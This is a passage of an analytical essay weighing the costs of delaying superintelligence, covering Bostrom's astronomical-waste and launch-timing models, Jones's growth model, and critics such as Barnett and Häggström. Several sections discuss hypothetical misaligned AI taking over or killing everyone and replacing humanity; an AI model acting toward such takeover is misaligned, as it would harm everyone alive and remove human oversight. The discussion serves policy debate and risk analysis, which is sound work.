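The exact number of future lives didn't matter to Bostrom, as long as it was huge. He assumed that these lives would be worth living and that a good life counts equally whenever it is lived, though he thought that modestly discounting the future would not change his conclusion.

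Settling space one second sooner would add trillions of lives, which seems to favour haste. The "waste" in Bostrom's title is the loss from delay, although the online encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* points out that writers now often use the phrase for the loss from extinction. Extinction would be far worse than delay because it would lose the whole future rather than just the first small part. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can cause or prevent last for years or decades. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

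It's easy to redo the comparison. Suppose a good future would last *T* years and we have a probability *p* of reaching it. If we wait *D* years, the probability rises by *g*. Waiting is better when

(*p* + *g*) × (*T* − *D*) > *p* × *T*,

which is roughly when *g* is greater than *p* × *D*/*T*. If *T* is a billion years and *D* is 40 years, *g* needs to be at most 0.000004 percentage points.

On the biological estimate, and assuming each life lasts a century, a 40-year delay loses 4 × 10²² lives. The whole future would contain 10³⁰ lives, so reducing the risk by one percentage point saves 10²⁸ on average, or 250,000 times as many as the delay loses. The eight billion people alive today barely affect this comparison, even if the delay deprived each of them of a thousand years of life.

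Bostrom saw that this conclusion depends on the impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills. If none of them could have lived to enjoy the distant future anyway, each loses about 40 years of life. That would be a terrible disaster, but Bostrom put it in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Future generations count for little on this view, because almost anything that changes the course of history also changes who meets whom and which children they have. Our choices could therefore make few particular future people better or worse off.

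But Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance that some living people will benefit from radical life extension below about 1%. If they might live for billions of subjective years, they could lose an enormous amount through extinction or by dying of old age just before the treatment arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety. Bostrom returned to the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only existing people.

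### Which technologies should come first

Someone who accepts the impersonal argument doesn't have to favour slowing every technology. Differential technological development, the principle behind Eth's case for better brain probes, requires only developing technologies in a safer order. For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before anyone had the weapons. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink and Hobbs, 2025) lists three kinds of technology that may be worth advancing to reduce a risk: defences, safety technologies and substitutes.

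Alignment is a safety technology for superintelligence, so it should come first. Ordinary ageing research can be thought of as a substitute for superintelligence. A drug that kept people healthy to 150 would deliver, without the danger, part of what they hope to get from a superintelligence, so nobody needs to hold it back until AI is safe. Only enhancements that people could not develop without a superintelligence have to wait for one.

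Whether to hasten emulation depends on whether research towards it would speed up brain-inspired AI. Emulation also needs powerful computer hardware. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks faster hardware progress is probably bad on the impersonal view, because AI would arrive sooner and its builders could rely on brute force instead of understanding. A supporter of emulation could therefore reasonably want better brain scanners but slower progress in chips.

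Early success against ageing would also make waiting easier to accept for people with a person-affecting view. Katja Grace, who wrote that summary, agrees that they should probably favour speed at present. But she adds that once specific technologies offer even a modest chance of greatly extending life, they should fear catastrophe again, because they would have long lives to lose. An AI safety organisation that wanted the public to back a long halt would therefore have a selfish reason to support anti-ageing research.

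People disagree about whether medicine can advance that far while AI is delayed. Barnett (2026) argues for speed in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. A reader suggested that governments could slow down language models and still speed up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Barnett answered that medical progress needs a whole economy behind it. Extra spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depend on other industries, such as the large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects general-purpose AI workers to do far more for health than specialised tools, and he thinks they are dangerous because they are useful.

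If Barnett is right, a halt on general AI would delay some life extension however much money went to biologists. But his example shows only that research money is not enough by itself, not how much medicine could achieve with today's AI and today's industries, which are much more advanced than those of 1925.

### Whether AI successors would be as good

Barnett's main objection is that Bostrom's argument works for asteroids but not for AI. An asteroid could end complex life and leave the universe empty. An AI that killed everyone would presumably still exist, and might build a civilisation and settle the galaxies itself. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but the universe would still contain intelligent life. We would then have to weigh the risk to those eight billion against what AI could do for them, and leave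 the 10²³ potential people out of the comparison.

Barnett had argued earlier that the usual case for delay is less utilitarian than its supporters think. A utilitarian cares about the welfare of any being that can have it, so to prefer a human future to an AI one, she needs evidence that the AIs would have no experiences, or worse ones, or would create less good. Barnett accepted that someone could argue this, but said that advocates of delay rarely do. He suspected that they simply prefer the human species. He also pointed out that we don't regard it as the end of all value when one generation dies and others take its place.

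One reply was that the preference can't be for the species in any biological sense, because many people who worry about the far future expect emulated humans to fill it. Barnett answered that these people still favour a species, but count faithful digital copies as members. That answer seems too hasty to me.

An emulation would keep the affections and moral scruples of the person it came from, and someone could value it for those rather than for its human origin. Anyone who did would have the same reason to welcome an AI that shared them, but the worry is that a misaligned AI wouldn't.

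Others argued that human children share most of our values through their genes and upbringing, whereas an AI might share very few. Barnett answered that real AIs will learn from human data, so they will not be a random sample of possible minds. That is a fair point about AI in general, but the AIs in question have killed everybody, which is some evidence that they care little about other minds.

Barnett recommends suspending judgement about which future would be better and deciding by the effects on people alive now. But suspending judgement can also be a reason to wait. People who delay AI can still build it if they later learn that AIs would make excellent successors, whereas if they go ahead and learn the opposite, it is too late. This argument is weaker if the delay becomes permanent, and Barnett worries that delay could entrench human control.

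In a comment on the 2026 essay, David Denkenberger objected that the two futures would have to be almost exactly equal in value for the choice between them not to matter. With 10³⁰ lives at stake, even a difference of one part in a billion is worth 10²¹ lives. Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover now might only delay it, leaving humans in control for a moment by cosmic standards. Denkenberger also thought this likely, but not certain. He argued that if there were even a one in a billion chance of keeping control permanently, and a human future were significantly better, the stakes would still be astronomical.

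The arithmetic in that answer is right, but it could also support the other side. Someone who gave a one in a billion chance to AIs making far better use of the universe could produce an equally enormous number in favour of letting them take over. The size of the future shows that the choice between human and AI successors could matter a great deal, but judging which is better requires a view about what the AIs would be like.

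There are some reasons to expect worse. Dylan Richardson suggested that AI minds might have only brief moments of experience, or periods of agony, and might never build a civilisation. Toby Tremlett warned that somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before machines could look after themselves. The power stations would soon fail, and the AIs would stop too. That would leave the universe empty, as in Bostrom's argument, so Barnett's objection does not apply to this case.

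Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 30 years, and nobody would start a war to produce benefits a billion years from now. I think this is his best argument, although the long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of most events, because extinction is permanent.

Another reader, Charlie Guthmann, observed that a visitor five million years ago could not have predicted the details of human history but might have guessed that the arrival of humans would be bad for chimpanzees. He added that someone who claims not to know what harm AI will do can't treat its medical benefits as guaranteed.

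### Whether the danger would ever end

The calculation with a billion-year future also assumes that if humanity survived AI, it would go on surviving. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if we live in a fairly short "time of perils", after which the risk falls below 1% per century and stays there. Thorstad examines three arguments for expecting such a drop, including that humanity will grow wiser, and finds none convincing.

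Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, forever. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 1% of five centuries, or five years, to humanity's expected future. If the risk instead falls to one in a million per century after this one, humanity can expect to last about 100 million years if it survives this century, and the same cut adds a million years. Most of the case for very long delays therefore depends on the belief that later centuries will be safe.

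Many people who worry about AI also expect it to make the long-term future safer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics. So the same person can fear superintelligence more than anything else and still think that the long future depends on eventually having one. Someone who holds both views has reason to want it built safely, even if that takes longer, but not to postpone it forever.

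Waiting has its own dangers, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs these dangers against progress in safety. In its example, the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, and the risk from deploying AI falls by a tenth each year. The best time to deploy is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, because another year of work would then remove only 0.1 percentage points, the same as the background risk for that year. If the AI risk starts at 20%, the wait is about 30 years, which is long for somebody aged 80 but far shorter than Bostrom's 10 million years.

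The background risk may be higher than this. *Superintelligence 27* describes an objection by Kenzi Amodei, who points out that we see no sign of alien civilisations among some 10²² stars, so something seems to stop them from spreading. It probably isn't hostile AI, since an AI that took over would spread just as visibly as its makers. If we have yet to face the obstacle, it is more likely to be some other danger, perhaps one that arrives before AI. But we may equally have passed it already. If life hardly ever starts, for example, the lack of visible aliens is no reason to hurry.

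### The price of a year

Few defenders of delay would wait 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. In an online discussion with a critic of delay, one AI safety researcher said he would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

The reduction in risk he would require to justify a year's wait is mostly to offset things that could go wrong during that year. He guessed that even if the United States were taking strong precautions, there would be about a 1% chance each year of a shock, such as a war or a pandemic, that might leave AI in less careful hands. If he ignored such shocks and counted only the people who would die while waiting, he would require a reduction of just 0.002 percentage points. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so he was giving those deaths about one 350th of the weight they would have if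 only living people mattered.

Someone objected that even 0.1 percentage points was too high, because no government would knowingly accept a one in a thousand chance of extinction to get AI a year sooner. The objector thought society would accept closer to 0.01 points. The researcher replied that governments already accept large risks from nuclear weapons that they could reduce.

The critic of delay thought that ordinary morality supports a figure closer to a full percentage point. People spend vastly more on healthcare than on preventing extinction, and they are having fewer children, which suggests that they care mainly about those already alive. The researcher replied that people also spend very little on curing ageing, and that they mind the deaths of children and younger adults most. The death rate for Americans in their thirties is about 0.25% a year. He roughly halved that to allow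 for people's special concern for children, which brought him back to about 0.1 percentage points.

These prices imply very different demands on a long halt:

| Basis for the price | Cut in risk needed for one year's delay | For 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's impersonal argument, with a billion-year future | 0.0000001 points | 0.000003 points |
| The researcher, counting only deaths during the wait | 0.002 points | 0.06 points |
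| The researcher, including wars and other shocks | 0.1 points | 3 points |
| Living people only (rough) | 0.7 to 1 point | 21 to 30 points |

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he rejects a ten-year delay that cut it by one. The second delay equals 0.1 points a year, the rate at which the researcher would be indifferent between delaying and going ahead. So Barnett's values are closer to the researcher's than their conclusions suggest.

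They disagree much more about what a delay would achieve. The researcher thinks a well-timed slowdown of five years could halve the risk. If the risk is 20%, that is a reduction of two percentage points per year of delay, enough to justify the slowdown by every figure in the table. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and he expects the same of AI. Those who fear superintelligence reply that a single failure might leave no one alive to fix it.

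Moral views matter most when judging very long halts, including the one that Soares and Yudkowsky want so that enhanced people can solve alignment. A 30-year halt that cut the risk by five percentage points would be well worth it under the researcher's trade-off between delay and risk, but not on a strictly person-affecting view.

### Why waiting is not rejection

None of these arguments for delay depends on thinking that long life or greater intelligence is bad. Bostrom counts a later start as a loss, and his larger estimate of the loss consists entirely of minds running on computers. His examples of what living people could gain from the distant future are greatly expanded mental powers and indefinitely long lives. He is willing to postpone these things to make it more likely that they happen at all.

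Bostrom counts permanent losses of potential as existential risks even if nobody dies. Unlike a temporary delay, a permanent ban on enhancement would plausibly qualify if uploads and other enhanced people could have much better lives, or if there could be many more of them. In the formula above, such a ban is a delay with no end, and no reduction in risk could make up for losing the entire benefit. Someone who puts AI safety first for Bostrom's reasons therefore has nearly as strong a reason to oppose a permanent ban as to oppose reckless AI.

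Current proposals for delay can also aim only to postpone superintelligence. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project, which produced the 2040 proposal, doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether and wants the world to be ready when it comes.

The impersonal view is hard to accept for the eighty-year-old neighbour in Section 1, who doesn't have time to wait until 2040, let alone for a generation of enhanced children. People who hold the view can accept that her death would be a real loss and that earlier AI might have prevented it. But on this view her life is one among 10³⁰, and she may well think that the interests of people who don't exist have been put ahead of hers.

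## Whether delaying AI costs the lives that life extension could save

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could cure ageing, delaying it might mean that many people die who could have been saved. In his 2026 paper on when to launch a superintelligence, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, unlike in his 2003 argument for patience. He finds that they would often live longer on average if somebody launched soon, even at a high risk of killing everyone.

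Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and building AI to surgery. The patient will die fairly soon without surgery, may die on the operating table, and will live for many more years if the operation works. She also has to decide when to have it, because a better surgeon may turn up next year if she lives that long. Bostrom prefers this comparison to one that people who fear AI sometimes make with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks a life she would otherwise keep.

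### Now or never

The simplest version of the argument allows only two choices, launching a superintelligence today or never launching one. Suppose that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). Suppose also that a successful launch would give everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about one in 1,400. If their risk stayed at that level, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

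If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, average remaining life after choosing to launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years when

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If success gave people an average of 1,400 years, even an 80% risk of extinction would leave them with 280 years on average, seven times the 40 they have now. The acceptable risk depends on how much life the technology adds. If success extended the average to only 60 years, people should refuse any risk above 1 − 40/60, or one third.

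The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. With a constant yearly risk *m*, average remaining life is 1/*m*, so launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after success were twice as good, the highest tolerable risk would rise from 97% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case, and from a third to two thirds in the 60-year case.

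The 97% figure also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many economists would discount it. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an ordinary remaining life is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 discounted years, and a life after a successful launch is worth about 33. The life after launch is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest tolerable risk falls to 44%. That is still far more than most people would knowingly accept, but the drop shows how much of the original result depends on years lived centuries from now.

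One reader took the paper to say that a 97% risk was acceptable. Bostrom replied that this description would be highly misleading. He meant only that average life expectancy would rise even at that risk, and the calculation ignores much else that matters. It also leaves out the option most advocates of a halt want, which is to launch later, when the danger is lower.

### How long to wait

Waiting is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk fast enough to outweigh the deaths that occur in the meantime. Suppose the risk today is 20%. Launching now gives people an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting, which lowers the group's average by 28 years. People also live through the year of waiting, so the net loss is 27 years. Each percentage point off the risk adds 14 years to the average. Waiting is therefore better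 if the risk will fall by more than 27/14, or about 1.9, percentage points in the coming year.

In symbols, let *P* be the present risk and *V* the average length of life after success. People should go on waiting while

yearly fall in *P* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − 1/*V*.

The first term on the right is the chance that someone dies during the year and misses a launch that would have worked. The second is a small credit for the year of ordinary life. A higher present risk makes waiting easier to justify, because a launch today would probably fail anyway. If the risk is 80%, it needs to fall by only about 0.4 percentage points a year to justify waiting.

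Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each year. Each year of research therefore cuts the risk by fewer percentage points than the last, until the reduction no longer makes up for the deaths that occur during the wait. If *r* is the proportional rate of decline, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The table gives that level of risk for four rates of progress, along with some of Bostrom's results for how long to wait.

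| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

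The longest waits come when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but real, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and often pointless if it is very slow. The figures in the second column are more alarming. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, people in the model go ahead with AI while there is still a nearly one in five chance that everyone dies, because by then each further year of waiting would do them more harm than good.

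These waits are probably too short, because the model overestimates how many people would die during a brief delay. Bostrom assumes a constant yearly risk of death, which has to be 2.5% to give people an average of 40 more years. But most people die late in life, and the actual yearly death rate is about 0.75%. At that rate, if the risk from AI is 20%, waiting is justified when that risk falls by about half a percentage point a year, rather than 1.9 points.

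The effect on the best launch date can be large. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the same formula with a death rate of 1% a year gives a wait of more than eight years instead of eight months, and a risk at launch of 8% instead of 19%. That death rate is slightly above today's because the people now alive will get older. The now-or-never result is unaffected, since it uses only the total of 40 years. A constant rate is also less misleading over several decades, when most people who are now middle-aged would die. A serious chance of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be a reason to use a rate above 1%.

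### Discounting, caution and age

Most of the paper's refinements change the length of the wait without changing the general pattern. Here are the effects of adding three of them in turn, when safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year:

| Assumptions | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
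| Also make life twice as good after success | none | 6.7 years |
| Also add risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting here because it reduces the value of the distant centuries people could gain from a successful launch, while the danger of dying soon keeps most of its weight. The effect is much larger when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% of its level each year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. But if life after success would be much better as well as longer, people who discount the future also want the improvement to start early, and discounting can then shorten the wait.

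Risk aversion matters because people don't usually value a doubled lifespan twice as much as the life they have. As Bostrom notes, few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. His main estimate of this reluctance comes from health economics studies and is fairly mild. Someone with the preferences he assumes would accept the coin flip if winning gave them about two and a half times as much discounted life. For people who would refuse that bet, the best wait is longer than his tables suggest.

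An average also hides a conflict between age groups. If the neighbour can expect eight more years, her yearly risk of death is about one in eight. At a 20% risk from AI, under the rule she should wait only if safety research will cut that risk by 9.9 percentage points in the coming year. A healthy 20-year-old already has a yearly risk of one in 1,400, the same as she would have after a successful launch, so she should wait for even a tiny reduction in the risk from AI.

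Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that if we give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, as many moral views do, society should move faster than equal weighting would imply, because the worst-off have less to lose and are less able to wait for better odds.

Someone might answer that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so priority should go to the young, who could lose the decades that the old have had. Bostrom agrees that this view would make the best wait significantly longer. But he suspects that it appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation would remove. Even today, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up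 at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Fast to the harbour, then a pause

In the models so far, people could launch a superintelligence today. A more realistic version separates the years before anyone can build general AI from a deliberate pause between building it and fully deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster during the pause, because researchers could test the actual system and use it to help with their work.

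In one of his scenarios, general AI is five years away, and until then safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Once the system exists, researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next twelve. The rate then falls to 5% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. At these rates, a 16-month pause once the system exists removes 48% of the remaining risk, while the five years beforehand remove only 23%.

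When Bostrom includes discounting, a better life after success, and risk aversion, the best pause in this scenario is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, 16 months if it starts at 50%, and five years if it starts at 95%. He then also lets people speed up the earlier stage, the five-year approach. It is usually best to hurry through that stage and then pause, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk starts at 20%, people do best to skip the approach, if they can, and then pause for 16 months. At 80%, they should keep the full five years and then pause for a little over two more.

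He also considers a case in which nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The initial risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and the system goes through repeated tests that dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In the same five-year scenario, the average pause rises from 1.3 years without tests to 3.2 years with them, and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. Tests help because developers can launch early if the results are good and hold back if they are bad, so their value depends on whether the people in charge would really hold back.

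Bostrom assumes the rates of progress in these scenarios, and the advice to hurry depends on them. If researchers learned little from having the finished system, or if its makers refused to stop once they had it, hurrying would only bring the danger closer. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because this needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks current leads last only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. Developers would therefore need some agreement with their rivals before they could pause for as long as his model implies they should.

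*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity. If developers care mainly about themselves, spreading safety techniques might not reduce the danger, because a reckless developer could respond to a somewhat safer system by launching it sooner.

### Why longer life matters more than wealth

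Charles Jones, an economist using growth theory, also found that the case for taking risks depends on life extension. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), he asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for rapid economic growth. His answer depends partly on how quickly extra money stops making people better off.

In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would run a one in three risk of extinction and, if they survived, would be 55 times richer. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster, at a rate many economists find more plausible, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk. Americans already value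 a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and as they get richer, they should be less willing to risk their lives for more wealth.

Jones then supposed that adopting the AI carries a single risk of extinction at the start, and that it might also halve the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. This would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He calculated the highest risk worth taking for two settings of a parameter, γ, that measures how quickly the benefits of extra consumption tail off:

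| What AI provides | Highest tolerable risk, γ = 2 | Highest tolerable risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth barely changes how much extinction risk is tolerable, while halving the death rate multiplies the tolerable risk by about six in one case and fourteen in the other. Jones's explanation is that extinction and ordinary death both take people's lives. A person can run out of good uses for money, but a lower chance of dying next year directly offsets a higher chance of dying today.

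Most of the increase comes from the lower death rate, and the rest comes from faster growth. Jones's planner discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the death rate. A life with a 1% yearly risk of death is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years, and one with a 0.5% risk is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. Someone with the shorter life would break even by accepting a 25% risk of losing everything for a chance at the longer one.

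Giving the future more weight makes the result more extreme. With a much lower discount rate and unlimited consumption, the tolerable risk for γ = 2 falls to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality, but rises to 91% if AI halves it. Jones can count future generations and still find a large risk tolerable, despite the argument that they make even a tiny risk unacceptable, because his planner must adopt the AI now or never have it. Refusing would therefore leave every later generation with shorter lives. If people could adopt it later and more safely, those generations would still get most of the benefit.

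Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's work, added the option of pausing. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his table of the best pauses. With the code corrected, a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

### People who are not yet alive

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds this startling because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people care about them. Bostrom states the restriction openly, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless policies that others may draw from the paper. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving one that includes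 future generations for a future that may never come.

In reply to similar complaints, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He thinks it might be part of a more plausible view, and that examining the parts one at a time is useful. He also pointed out that governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and spend far more on the present population than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change.

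His critic in that exchange answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Most politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life. This seems right, and even a moderate concern for the future changes the results a good deal.

One reader showed this by recalculating the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch then drops from 19% to about 6%, and these people still expect to live about 1,000 more years. If they were willing to give up half their life expectancy, every wait in the first table would be at least 28 years.

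A count of life-years also leaves out some of what living people want. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that they want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom had considered people's wishes for their children. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and he expects the two effects roughly to cancel out. That answer covers concern for particular people, but he left the wish for humanity to survive for a separate analysis of extinction risk.

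Another reader compared two bargains. In one, a launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone. In the other, it is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and the rest live for 1,400 years. Each person has the same chance of survival in both, so the bargains are equal under the simplest model. Most people would find the second monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares about that should think the first is even worse.

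Bostrom answered that organising a lottery to kill people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would produce very unequal outcomes. Jones recognises the same weakness in his model, in which a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He says people who reject this equivalence may want stricter limits on risk.

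### Who would benefit, and how soon

In Bostrom's models, everyone gets the full benefit on the day of a successful launch. Critics doubt that the treatments would reach everyone, and one asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received them. The average person's remaining life would then rise by about four and a half hours, and hardly any risk would be worth taking. But access would have to be extremely narrow to overturn the now-or-never result. If one person in ten had 1,400 years left and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the highest tolerable risk would be 77%, although nine in ten people would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit.

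Life-extending treatments may also reach people slowly, even with advanced AI. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of general intelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. A superintelligence might shorten these stages, but it would still have to manufacture the treatments and persuade people to take them.

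If the treatments took ten years to arrive after any launch, average life after success would fall from 1,400 years to about 1,100 in his model. This hardly affects the waiting rule, because delaying the launch by a year would still delay the treatments by a year. A smaller benefit would change the rule more. If success gave people only 60 more years on average, a fall in risk of about a third of a percentage point a year would justify waiting, instead of 1.9 points.

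Death is also the worst outcome in the models. A reader argued that an AI obedient to a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which some would consider worse than dying. Any real chance of that would lower the risk worth taking. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the chance of misalignment could be higher than the chance of death.

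### Whether waiting would make AI safer

The waiting rule requires an estimate of how fast safety research will reduce the danger, and nobody has a reliable one. If research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, so people should either launch at once or never launch. If it does make progress, whether to wait, and for how long, depends on the rate of progress and on the starting risk, which experts put anywhere from almost zero to near certainty.

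Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about both the starting risk and how fast it will fall. Bostrom's table gives a wait of 58 years when the risk starts at 99% and falls by only a thousandth of its level each year. Yudkowsky and Soares would also reject the assumption of steady progress, because they hope that enhanced people will later do much better research.

The same model can represent that hope. Suppose that launching AI today has a 99% chance of killing everyone, that ordinary research doesn't lower this risk, and that enhanced researchers will reduce it to 10% in 30 years. A person can expect to live 14 more years if AI is launched now and 40 if it never is. If the launch is delayed by those 30 years, she has a 47% chance of surviving until then, and her average remaining life is about 616 years. She should therefore want the halt even if she cares only about how long she lives.

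Even if the enhanced researchers have only a one in ten chance of success, and nobody launches unless they succeed, she can expect about 98 years. She would prefer this plan to an immediate launch if she put the risk of launching now above 93%. Someone who put it at 50% would expect 700 years from launching now and would think the halt a terrible mistake. So two people who care only about those now alive can reach opposite views on a halt because they estimate the danger differently.

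### Consent

A heart patient normally decides for herself whether to have an operation, but building a superintelligence would affect everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's people should give informed consent before anyone builds one. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a permanent ban. He also doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in the models. He expects most would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years.

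Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, but he responded when Kulveit made a similar point about the surgery comparison. He said that analyzing the options can help a patient without taking the decision away from her. Likewise, one can study how a launch date would affect people's interests without settling who should choose the date. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so the useful question is how people might nudge it.

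That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a developer the right to act on the result. An average gain in life expectancy doesn't entitle a surgeon to operate on people who refused. Requiring consent would also mean a real loss for some people, since a majority vote against launching would bind the neighbour, who might have gladly taken the risk. The surgery comparison can't resolve this, because one person can't take the risk of a launch without imposing it on everyone else.

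### How life extension could make people more patient

In all of these models, people want AI sooner because they are dying. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would therefore make them more willing to wait, and his model can be used to estimate how much more.

Here is how the best wait changes when the yearly death rate falls, if the AI risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. As in his simplest timing model, every year of life counts equally.

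| Yearly death rate without superintelligence | Fall in risk needed to justify another year at 20% risk | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 1.9 points | 19% | 8 months |
| 1 in 80 | 0.9 points | 10% | 6.6 years |
| 1 in 400 | 0.1 points | 1.7% | 24 years |

Halving the death rate gives safety researchers about six more years. Cutting it by 90% gives them 23 more years, enough to reduce the risk at launch to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise have been. Both the delay and the longer lives are in the interest of people now alive, so nobody has to sacrifice anything for future generations.

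A credible prospect of life-extending treatment could change people's minds about delaying AI even before the treatment is available. Bostrom imagines that people become confident of a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years. They would face today's risk of death for five years and a tenth of it for the next 45, so about as many of them would die during a 50-year delay as would die in nine and a half years at today's risk.

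The effect is weaker in his more elaborate models. In the scenario with general AI five years away, he supposes that the death rate drops to one in 1,400 as soon as the AI exists. The best pause then lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the AI risk starts at 50%, and from 5 years to 13.6 if it starts at 95%. The pause doesn't lengthen further because most of the safety progress comes early in it, and because people who discount the future at 3% a year still want a better life sooner, even when they are in little danger of dying.

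A more dangerous world would shorten the best pause instead. If the death rate doubled to one in 20 when general AI became possible, the best pause in the 95% case would shrink from five years to 16 months. The rate might double because weaker AI systems had helped someone start a war or make a biological weapon. Life extension therefore makes people more patient only if they are also reasonably safe from other disasters.

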